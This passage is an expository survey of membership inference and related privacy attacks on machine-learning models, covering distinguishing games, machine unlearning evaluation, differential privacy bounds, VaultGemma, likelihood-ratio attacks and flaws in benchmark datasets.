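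Some of the reductions preserve the attacker's full advantage. For example, an attribute attacker can be turned into a membership attacker, which hides a record's attribute, has the attribute attacker guess it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. Its true positive rate is the attribute attacker's accuracy on members, and its false positive rate is the attribute attacker's accuracy on outsiders, so the two advantages are equal on Yeom and colleagues' measure. The reverse reduction uses an attacker who tries one value at random, and it divides the advantage by the number of possible values. Yeom and colleagues also tested a version that tries every value and picks the most common one that the membership attacker accepts. On the warfarin data, this version did better than the direct attribute attack.

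Any membership attacker can also play the game in which the adversary chooses the data, and can get the same advantage by choosing the records at random. A successful reconstruction attacker can be used in that game too. Suppose it recovers the missing record to within the allowed error 80% of the time, and the two candidates are almost always more than twice that error apart. Picking the candidate closer to the reconstruction then gives an advantage of about 0.6. A limit on the advantage in this game therefore protects against membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks, although the guarantee for reconstruction depends on how varied the records are.

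Getting from membership to reconstruction is much harder. Salem and colleagues' reduction divides the advantage by the number of possible records, and there are so many possible photographs that the resulting advantage is too small to be useful.

Most of their counterexamples use a very simple "training algorithm" that publishes the total of a set of one-bit records, such as whether each patient smokes. With 10,000 records and an even split between smokers and non-smokers, they prove that no membership attacker has an advantage above 0.01. But an attacker who knows the other 9,999 bits can subtract them from the total and recover the last one exactly. Security against membership inference therefore doesn't guarantee security against reconstruction. The reconstruction game gives the adversary much more information, which is why reconstruction can succeed where membership inference fails, even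 though recovering a record sounds harder than recognising one. Protection against a membership attacker who also knows the rest of the data does limit how well anyone can reconstruct which of two known candidates was used.

The same total also reveals which population the patients came from. If half of one population smokes and 60% of another, the totals will be close to 5,000 and 6,000, typically varying by about 50 either way, so they are easy to tell apart. Adding enough noise to hide any single patient, as differential privacy does, makes little difference, because the amount of noise needed does not grow with the number of patients. Protection against distribution inference and protection in the other four games are therefore independent, and neither guarantees the other. For example, an algorithm that strips the name of the testing environment from each record and publishes everything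 else hides the environment completely but reveals every member.

Suppose researchers test a membership attack on a classifier trained on patients from one hospital, and take their non-members from another. An attacker can score well just by recognising the hospital. Salem and colleagues analysed a game of this kind, due to Humphries and colleagues, using a hybrid argument in which the intermediate case is a new patient from the first hospital. Telling a member from this new patient is membership inference, and telling the new patient from one at the second hospital reduces to distribution inference. The advantage in the combined game is at most the sum of the largest advantages in the two separate games, so a high score does not by itself show that the classifier leaks membership.

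### Has the classifier forgotten a record?

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR let people ask an organisation to erase their data. If the data were used to train a classifier, the organisation can retrain it from scratch without them, but this takes a lot of computation. *Machine unlearning* methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the existing weights. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) uses a distinguishing game to measure how well such methods work.

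1. The challenger randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set. The forget and test sets are the same size.
2. It trains a classifier on the retain and forget sets together, then applies the unlearning method to remove the forget set.
3. It flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary records from the forget set or from the test set.
4. The adversary examines the records and the unlearned classifier, and guesses which set the records came from.

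The method's score is 1 minus the best advantage of any efficient attacker, so a perfect method scores 1. Retraining from scratch should be perfect, because the retrained classifier has seen neither set. With a single split, though, an attacker can appear to succeed even against retraining, for example if the forget set happens to contain easier photographs. Tu and colleagues average over all possible splits before taking the absolute value, and prove that every attacker's advantage against retraining is then exactly 0.

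There are too many splits to try them all, so in practice the evaluation uses two, with the forget and test sets swapped. Suppose an attacker says "forget set" for 60% of the photographs in one set and 50% of those in the other, whatever the classifier does. Its advantage is 0.1 in one run and −0.1 in the other, so the average is 0. Two random splits that overlap would not work as well, because an attacker with both splits built in could have an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

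Tu and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10, removing a tenth of the training data. Retraining scored 0.993 and leaving the classifier untouched scored 0.587. The best of six approximate methods, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. Two methods that adjust only the network's last layer scored 0.576 and 0.574, no better than the untouched classifier. On a more conventional score, based on how well an attack ranks forgotten records above test records, the untouched classifier did better than all six methods.

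They also prove that the advantage is at most

2·(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1))

if the unlearned classifier's distribution is close to that of a retrained one, with ε and δ measuring the closeness as in differential privacy. With δ at 0, the bound is about 0.1 when ε is 0.1, but it reaches 1 when ε is about 1.1 and says nothing beyond that. Their experiments used values of 50, 150 and 600. The scores fell as ε rose, which fits the direction of the theorem but does not test the bound itself.

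The scores also depend on the attacks. No records had been removed from the untouched classifier, yet the attackers' advantage against it was only 0.413. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to current attacks being weak, because they test one record at a time. A high score may therefore reflect weak attacks, and better ones could lower it.

The adversary in this game never sees the original classifier, but a real attacker may have kept a copy. Gao and colleagues defined a game for that situation, in which the adversary sees the classifier before and after the owner deletes one of two records and must guess which one was deleted. Even retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee that the deletion stays hidden, because the differences between the two versions may reveal the deleted record.

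## How does differential privacy limit the advantage, and why can the limit not be negligible?

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training, so it limits every membership attack, including those not yet invented. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea for published statistics such as totals and averages. The paper called it ε-indistinguishability, and the name "differential privacy" came later.

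### The game between neighbouring training sets

Two training sets are *neighbours* if they differ in one record. In the game, the adversary picks two neighbours, S and S′, the challenger trains on one of them, and the adversary has to work out which. The adversary can have unlimited computing time, all the weights and any amount of outside knowledge. A training algorithm T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set R of possible classifiers,

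Pr[T(S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) is in R] + δ.

These probabilities come only from the random choices in training. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome can be more than about 1.105 times as likely with one training set as with its neighbour. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit. Since R can be any set, it can be the set of classifiers that lead a particular adversary to answer "S". The inequality therefore holds for every test an adversary could run, and publishing the weights or answering more queries doesn't weaken it.

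The value of ε depends on what counts as a neighbour. Some authors define neighbours as two sets of equal size that differ by the replacement of one record, as in the game above, while others define them as a set and the same set plus one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with an ε of 1 for adding or removing a record may have an ε of 2 for replacing one.

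Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, is one of the simplest examples. A researcher asks people whether they have done something embarrassing. Each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false answer otherwise. With an ε of 1, people tell the truth 73.1% of the time, and either answer is e (about 2.72) times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The researcher knows how often people answer falsely, so she can correct the total. With 10,000 respondents, her estimate of the number who did it is typically off by about 96.

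If people trust the researcher with their true answers, she can instead add noise to the total before publishing it. Dwork and colleagues used *Laplace noise*, whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. Changing one person's answer moves the total by 1, so the probability of any published figure changes by at most that factor. With ε still at 1, the typical error is now about 1.4, however many people answered.

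### From ε to a limit on correct guesses

Suppose the two training sets differ in whether they contain a record z, and let R be the set of classifiers that make the adversary answer "member". The probability of R is then the true positive rate (TPR) when z is in the training set and the false positive rate (FPR) when it is not. The definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

It also applies to the classifiers that make the adversary answer "non-member", with the two training sets exchanged:

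1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities, and writing A for the advantage TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε · (1 − A) + 2δ. Therefore

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) proved this bound in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* and showed that it also holds in the membership experiment of Yeom and colleagues, where the challenger draws the records at random. The table gives the bound's values when δ is close to 0. The last column shows an earlier bound, e^ε − 1, from Yeom and colleagues.

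| ε | Largest possible advantage | Largest share of correct guesses | Earlier bound on the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 62.2% | 0.649 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 73.1% | no limit |
| 2 | 0.762 | 88.1% | no limit |
| 8 | 0.9993 | 99.97% | no limit |

The earlier bound reaches 1 when ε is ln 2, or about 0.69, and is useless above that. It uses only the first inequality, which for δ = 0 gives A ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR. The right side is largest when FPR is 1, but an adversary who calls every non-member a member can have no advantage, and the second inequality accounts for this. A bound by Erlingsson and colleagues, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), lies between the earlier bound and the one that uses both inequalities for small ε, and gives 0.63 when ε is 1.

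No better bound is possible from ε alone when δ is 0. In randomised response, an adversary who takes the reported answer as true is right with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which equals the value in the third column.

An ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little on its own. The ε of 19.61 that the US Census Bureau chose for the 2020 census would allow an adversary to be wrong only once in about 330 million guesses. These limits apply to the best conceivable adversary, and real attacks may be far less accurate.

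### Why a classifier that learns must leak

The owner of a classifier can reduce ε by adding more noise, but cannot make the advantage negligible without destroying what the classifier has learned.

To see why, suppose that training on 50,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs produces a classifier that outputs "cat" for a new photograph of a cat 99% of the time. If somebody reverses every label before training, the classifier outputs "cat" for such a photograph only 1% of the time. An adversary that submits one new photograph of a cat can tell the two cases apart with an advantage of 0.98.

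Reversing the labels one at a time gives a chain of 50,000 steps, each from one training set to a neighbour. The probability of the answer "cat" falls from 0.99 to 0.01 along the chain, so the average fall per step is 0.98/50,000, or about 0.00002. At least one step must have a fall that large, and the adversary can get an advantage of about 0.00002 by choosing the two training sets on either side of it. Picking a step at random gives the same advantage on average, so the adversary doesn't need to know which step is best.

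This is the hybrid argument used in reverse. If changing one record gives an advantage of at most η, then changing all n records gives at most nη. A useful classifier must change noticeably when all the labels change, so η must be at least about 1/n. Dwork and colleagues made the same argument about statistics. If the leakage per record is much smaller than 1/n, any two databases of that size produce almost the same output, so nobody can learn anything from the output.

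An advantage of 0.00002 is small, but 1/n is not a negligible function. Doubling the number of records only halves the minimum advantage. To reach an advantage of 2^(−80), which is ordinary in cryptography, an owner would need at least 10²⁴ records, whereas a cryptographer would only need a somewhat longer key.

The advantage can be kept close to the minimum when there is only one bit to learn. Suppose the 50,000 labels are votes on whether an unfamiliar word means "cat" or "dog". The owner counts the votes for "cat", adds Laplace noise with an ε of 0.0001, and announces whether the result is above or below 25,000. If the voters all agree, the announcement is right about 96% of the time, and an adversary trying to detect a change to one vote has an advantage of at most 0.00005. A neural network has to learn far more than one bit, and its owner normally accepts a much larger ε. The argument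 about 1/n therefore explains why the advantage can't be negligible, but not why it is as large as it is in practice.

Encryption avoids the problem because only the receiver, who has the key, needs to be able to tell the messages apart. Dwork and colleagues' model has only two parties, the mechanism that holds the data and the adversary who queries it, so the analyst who is supposed to learn something is in the same position as the adversary. A customer who asks the classifier whether a photograph shows a cat runs the same test as the adversary in the example.

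Repetition also weakens protection more than in cryptography, where a polynomial number of negligible advantages still adds up to a negligible one. If two hospitals each train a classifier with an ε of 1, a patient whose record is in both training sets is protected only by an ε of 2, and the limit on correct guesses rises from 73.1% to 88.1%. Protection is also weaker for groups. For a family of five whose records are all in one training set, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 5, and an adversary trying to tell whether the family took part could be right up to 99.3% of the time.

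### Why the definition uses a ratio

Cryptographers usually compare two distributions by the difference between probabilities. A negligible difference is too small to matter, but a difference of 1/n can still allow serious harm. Dwork and colleagues describe a mechanism that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record affects the output only if the mechanism picks that record, so the total variation distance between the outputs on neighbouring datasets is only 1/n, even though every release exposes someone's entire record.

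When δ is 0, the definition's bound on the ratio rules out this mechanism. If a record is in S but not in S′, the mechanism publishes it with probability 1/n on S and 0 on S′, so no finite ε bounds the ratio. In the 2017 journal version of *Calibrating Noise*, Dwork and colleagues reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy, in which each release sacrifices the privacy of a few people even though the risk to any one person is small.

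When δ is 1/n, a mechanism can publish one random record out of n and still satisfy the definition, even with an ε of 0. Dwork and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than 1/n.

### Would limiting the adversary's computing time help?

The definition of encryption considers only efficient adversaries. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009) applied the same restriction to differential privacy in *Computational Differential Privacy*, hoping to get more accurate results for the same ε. One of their definitions keeps the inequality with e^ε but requires it to hold only for efficient adversaries, and replaces δ with a negligible function of a security parameter.

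Without the negligible term, the new definition would be the same as the old one. For any output r, there is a very fast adversary that has r built in and returns 1 only when its input is r. If the inequality holds for all such adversaries with no allowance for error, it holds for every output. Summing over outputs then gives the original definition, which covers adversaries with unlimited time.

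Another of their definitions resembles semantic security and requires an imaginary mechanism that is differentially private in the full sense and whose outputs no efficient adversary can tell from the real mechanism's. Mironov and colleagues proved that any mechanism meeting this definition also meets the one based on the inequality. They left open whether the converse is true, but proved that it holds for a weaker version of the definition, in which the imaginary mechanism may be different for each pair of neighbours.

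One practical benefit of the computational version is that it can cover software that gets its noise from a pseudorandom generator, as software usually does. Such a generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that is supposed to look random to any efficient algorithm. The original guarantee does not strictly cover this software, because an adversary with unlimited time could try every seed.

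Accuracy can also improve when several parties hold the data. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a long string of bits and want to know how many positions differ. A standard cryptographic protocol can hide everything except the answer. But if they run it repeatedly, Alice can change one of her bits, see whether the answer goes up or down, and learn Bob's bit in that position. Adding noise prevents this. Mironov and colleagues' protocol for ordinary differential privacy has an error proportional to the answer, while the error of their computational protocols depends only on the privacy and security parameters. Later work proved that some gap of this kind is unavoidable.

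None of this makes the advantage negligible. The factor e^ε remains, and the adversary in the cats-and-dogs example only had to submit one photograph, which any efficient adversary can do.

### What the guarantee means for a real model

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. It isn't a classifier of the kind discussed so far, but the bound applies to the output of any training algorithm. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which repeats four steps 100,000 times.

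1. The program picks a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long.
2. For each sequence, it computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on that sequence.
3. It scales down any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
4. It combines the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and adjusts the weights.

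Step 3 limits how much one sequence can contribute, and the noise in step 4 helps to hide a contribution of that size. Each repetition leaks a little more, and the total leakage has an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an adversary can guess correctly at most 88.1% of the time.

That figure applies when the adversary has to tell whether the training data contained a particular sequence or a blank in its place. If the adversary has to choose between two candidate sequences, the two training sets are two changes apart, since the first sequence is replaced with a blank and the blank with the second sequence. The guarantee then weakens to an ε of 4, which allows the adversary to guess correctly up to 98.2% of the time.

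The guarantee also covers a single sequence, not a document or a person. Google's program joined short documents and split long ones to fill each 1,024-token sequence. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. Identical sequences count as separate records. For a text that appears in seven sequences, ε rises to 14, and the bound allows an adversary to be right more than 99.9999% of the time. Somebody whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee.

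The value of δ is also less reassuring than it looks. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is roughly 8 × 10⁻¹¹. By this rough count, δ is slightly larger than 1/n, rather than much smaller. The published values of ε and δ alone therefore don't rule out VaultGemma revealing a whole training sequence. That doesn't mean it does reveal one, since adding noise to gradients works nothing like publishing a random record.

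Sinha and colleagues also looked for memorised text. They took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They found no memorised text in VaultGemma, and some in every earlier Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about membership inference, because reproducing 50 tokens is much harder than recognising a sequence.

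The protection makes the model less accurate. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%. Gemma 3, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, scored 71.3%, and GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019, scored 51.1%. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, Gemma 3 39.8% and GPT-2 6.0%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the text generated by the same three models was correct. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

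### When records depend on one another

The bound for the membership experiment assumes that the challenger draws members and non-members independently from the same distribution. Repeated documents are an extreme violation of this assumption. More generally, real training sets often violate it because their records come from one place, such as a single hospital, and have features in common.

The game that Humphries and colleagues devised, with members from one hospital and non-members from others, allows for this. The challenger picks the training hospital at random. The adversary knows what each hospital's patients are like but not which hospital the challenger picked, so without the classifier it can only guess.

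The adversary can use the classifier to try to work out which hospital supplied the data. Switching hospitals changes all n records, but differential privacy limits the effect of changing only one. Applying the definition n times gives a factor of e^(nε). With 10,000 records and an ε of 0.01, this factor is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to limit the advantage. In the worst case, each hospital's records are all identical, so recognising the hospital is the same as recognising its repeated record.

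Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which is designed only to limit what one person's record adds. Dwork and colleagues likewise accept that a study linking smoking to lung disease lets people draw conclusions about a smoker, whether or not she took part. But an attacker who merely recognises the hospital is still right about the patients who took part, and those patients may not care how the attacker reached the answer.

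To see how large the effect can be, Humphries and colleagues ran existing attacks that do not use the dependence between records. They sorted records from the 1994 US census into two clusters of similar people, trained networks on 10,000 records from one cluster to predict who earned more than $50,000, and took the non-members from the other. With an ε of 1, the bound for independent records is 0.46, but the attacks achieved an advantage close to 1.

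Milder differences between members and non-members also affected how well attacks worked. After deleting the gender column, the researchers trained a network only on women, with an ε of 0.01, and used equal numbers of men and women as non-members. An attack on this network did about as well as it did on a network trained on a balanced set with no privacy protection. When they trained mostly on men, the attack's advantage could be negative. Incomes were easier to predict for women, so the network did better on the non-members, and the attack misclassified them as members.

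Some of the dependence came from how people collected the data. Two research groups extracted records from the same 1994 census with different rules. When Humphries and colleagues trained on one extract and took non-members from the other, the attacks did considerably better than on a random split, and even a small ε did little to stop them. In data on heart patients from four hospitals, the attacks also did better when all the members came from one hospital. The effect was smaller for hospital stays in one region of Texas.

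The owner of such data may be unable to notice the problem. In the gender experiment, the networks were about as accurate on new records with the same imbalance as on their training records, so the usual comparison of training and test accuracy would have shown almost no overfitting.

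## Does an average advantage near zero mean that every record is safe?

In the membership experiment, the challenger picks the record at random, so the advantage is an average over records. That average can be close to zero even if the attacker identifies a few people every time.

The advantage in the encryption game is also an average, over keys and over the sender's random choices, but it is small enough to rule out a noticeable group of exposed cases. Suppose an attacker does no worse than chance in any case and has an average advantage of η. Its advantage can be 1 in at most a share η of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above η. If η is 2^(−80), the attacker can fully break at most about one key in 10²⁴. More generally, its advantage can be t or more in at most a share η/t of cases, so at most about one key in 10²² gives it an advantage of even 0.01. An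 average advantage of 0.01 is too large to give the same assurance, because one case in a hundred could be fully exposed.

Suppose an attacker recognises 1% of members with certainty and answers "non-member" for everyone else. Its true positive rate is 1% and its false positive rate is 0, so its advantage is 0.01. It guesses correctly 50.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin-flipping, but it fully exposes ten members in every thousand.

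Another attacker might answer "member" for 50.5% of members and 49.5% of non-members. It has the same advantage and share of correct guesses, but its "member" answers are right only 50.5% of the time, so it exposes nobody.

### The case for low false positive rates

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should stop judging attacks by averages. They ran Yeom and colleagues' loss attack, which labels a photograph a member of the training set when its loss is low, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right about 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.2. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were members. An easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the classifier trained on it, so the attack can't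 confirm membership, though it can rule it out.

Most attacks give each record a score and answer "member" when the score is above a threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommended setting the threshold so that the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the true positive rate there. Low false positive rates matter most when members are rare. Among 1,000 candidates of whom 10 are members, an attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% correctly flags 5 members and wrongly flags 99 non-members. With the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one.

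Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a best advantage of about 0.29. The AUC is also an average, and more than half of it typically comes from false positive rates above 50%, which are useless to an attacker. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.505.

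### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Carlini and colleagues also designed an attack to do well on their measure. It compares how the classifier behaves on a record with how similar classifiers behave on the same record.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half do not.
2. It asks each shadow model for the probability p of the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
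3. It fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. It queries the target classifier and divides the height of the first curve at the observed value by the height of the second. If this likelihood ratio is above a threshold, it answers "member".

Suppose a classifier gives the right label a probability of 95%. This is weak evidence that an ordinary photograph of a lorry was in the training data, because models that never saw the photograph are just as confident. It is strong evidence for a photograph of a blurred lorry at an odd angle, because models that never saw that one give the right label a probability of only 10%.

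By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test on everything the attacker sees finds the most members possible at a given false positive rate. The attack approximates this test, because it uses only the classifier's output on the record and assumes that such outputs follow bell curves. It uses the same shadow models for every record. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day of computing.

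The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10. Shokri and colleagues' attack uses shadow models but doesn't adjust for how hard each record is. Long and colleagues' attack makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

| Attack | Advantage | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss) | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 0.07 | 2.2% |
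| Likelihood ratio | 0.28 | 8.4% |

Long and colleagues' attack had the smallest advantage but found far more members than either of the first two. The likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on a language model trained on Wikipedia text. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it still found 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

These figures are several years old, but the attack is still the usual benchmark. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) describes it as the strongest known attack on classifiers and language models.

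### Do well-trained classifiers leak less?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and their colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on classifiers trained more carefully. On CIFAR-10 with the original training recipe, the attack identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting, such as varying the training photographs more, cut this to 2.7%. Starting from a network already trained on a large public collection of photographs cut it to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first change and 97.0% with the second, so the owner did not have to give up accuracy for privacy.

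The original classifier's training and test accuracy differed by only about 6 percentage points, so comparing them would not have shown how much the classifier leaked. Its average loss, however, was 71 times as high on test photographs as on training photographs. In the two better-trained classifiers, that ratio was 1.9 and 1.4.

Earlier experiments had also chosen the threshold using the target classifier's scores on records whose membership the researchers already knew. A real attacker has to take the threshold from its shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the CIFAR-10 classifier with the stronger measures against overfitting, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely. About 91% of the "member" answers were right if one candidate in ten was a member, but only 67% were right if one in a hundred was.

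Repeating the training also considerably changed which records the attack flagged at very low false positive rates. An owner therefore can't run one attack, remove the records it flags and assume the rest are safe. Ranking records by their likelihood ratios gave more stable results, although the very top of the ranking still varied.

### Attackers who never look at the model

Humphries and colleagues' experiments with different hospitals showed that attacks can succeed because members and non-members come from different places. Research on language models had the same problem on a large scale. Companies often neither publish their training data nor set aside a random part of it, so researchers had to collect non-members afterwards, and many chose texts written after the model's training ended.

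In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight published collections of members and non-members with "blind" attacks, which never query the model. On all eight, a blind attack beat the best published result from an attack that used the model. The table gives true positive rates for five of the collections, at a false positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

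| Collection | What gives membership away | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | Members date from before 2017, non-members from 2023 onwards | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Preprints up to February 2023 against March 2023 | Years of the cited papers | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints from February 2023 against March 2023 | Changes in topic | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Foreign characters in captions, which translation removed from the non-members | 2.5% | 8.9% |
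| Gutenberg (books) | Slight differences in how researchers collected the two groups | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, a blind attack that extracted the dates in each text and checked whether any fell in 2023 or later had a true positive rate of 52.3%, already better than the best published attack. A classifier that only counted words reached 94.7%. On the preprints from all months, the blind attack answered "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, and it made no false positives. Even a one-month gap was detectable, because papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a marker from the paper template of a conference with a deadline that month.

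A blind attack can't reveal anything about the model, so its success shows that the collection is faulty. The published attacks may still have extracted something from the model, but their scores on these collections are no evidence that they did.

Removing duplicates can also create a difference between members and non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who delete non-members that closely resemble a training text. If two copies of a rare document are both non-members, both remain, but a non-member whose copy is in the training set is deleted. The paper cites Meeus and colleagues, who found that a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some collections built this way.

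The remedy is to remove duplicates from the whole collection and then split it at random before training. For models that already exist, Wang and colleagues use a copy saved partway through training. They treat texts the model had seen by then as members and texts that came later in training as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, both groups have the same distribution. Blind attacks on this split had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method works only when the developers publish the data, the saved copies and the exact training order.

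When no clean split is possible, researchers can still measure the error. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a reference model that never trained on the data, and counts only the test's extra accuracy on the target model as evidence of leakage. But if the test is already 95% accurate on the reference model, the extra accuracy can be at most 5 percentage points.

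### How much do language models leak?

On their clean split, Wang and colleagues tried six published attacks on Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible explanations for weak results of this kind. One is that developers train on huge collections and often use each text only once, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that many non-members overlap heavily with training texts, which makes them harder to tell apart from members.

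However, the six attacks avoid training shadow models, which takes a lot of computation for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to about a billion weights, so that they could run the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models per target. When the target had seen each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the target's size. On the bell-curve assumption, that is a best advantage of roughly 0.07 to 0.29. The leakage didn't simply grow with size, since the AUC was highest for a model with 85 million weights and was 0.553 for the largest model. Leakage did increase with repetition. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

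The published version of the study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, adds that an attack's decisions about individual texts can be unstable even when its AUC is above one half. Because training is random, many of the attack's decisions were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection, can leak much more. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, describe an attack that compares the fine-tuned model with the original, which is often public. The attack uses the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction for the next token is wrong. It measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token at each place,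 then divides the total rise by the total fall. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training set.

With GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this attack found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at 0.1%. The best earlier attack found 17.5% and 1.8% on the same models. On news articles, this attack found 82.6% and 33.1% at the same two rates.

The fine-tuning method made a large difference. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of extra ones, the 82.6% fell to 1.5%. For Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the figure fell from 99.0% to 17.6%.

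### What can a measurement prove?

Apart from sampling error, an attack's advantage is only a lower bound on the best possible advantage, because a better attack may exist. For example, the loss attack found practically no CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the likelihood-ratio attack then found 8.4% of members under the same conditions.

Small advantages are also hard to detect. An attacker with advantage a is right with probability ½ + a/2. In n independent trials, the share of correct guesses typically varies by about 1/(2√n) by chance. The attacker's excess over one half, a/2, reaches twice that size when n is about 4/a².

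| Advantage | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 0.00002 (about the minimum for learning from 50,000 records) | 10 billion |
| 2^(−80) | about 6 × 10⁴⁸ |

No experiment could therefore confirm a cryptographic level of security.

Counting only correct guesses can waste evidence. The attacker who recognises 1% of members with certainty would name about five people in 1,000 trials, all of them members. Five people named at random would all be members only once in 32 times, so 1,000 trials give fairly good evidence, compared with the 40,000 in the table. The number of trials needed for such an attacker grows like 1/a rather than 1/a². An advantage of 2^(−80) would still require more than 10²⁴ trials.

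An AUC can miss this attacker too. Wang and colleagues measured AUCs with a standard error of about 0.013, which is too large to distinguish an attack with an AUC of 0.505 from guessing. A small group of texts could therefore still be exposed.

Measuring the risk to one person takes much more work, because each trial needs a newly trained classifier. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a thousand classifiers trained without her record would produce only one false positive on average, so a reasonable estimate would need several thousand classifiers. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that playing the full game is often impractical for this reason. Researchers usually train one target classifier and test thousands of records against it, which again gives an average over records.

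### Auditing differential privacy

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on leakage, and an attack gives a lower limit. *Privacy auditing* compares the two. If TNR is the share of non-members that the attacker calls non-members, and FNR is the share of members that it calls non-members, the two inequalities behind the ε bound rearrange to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR).

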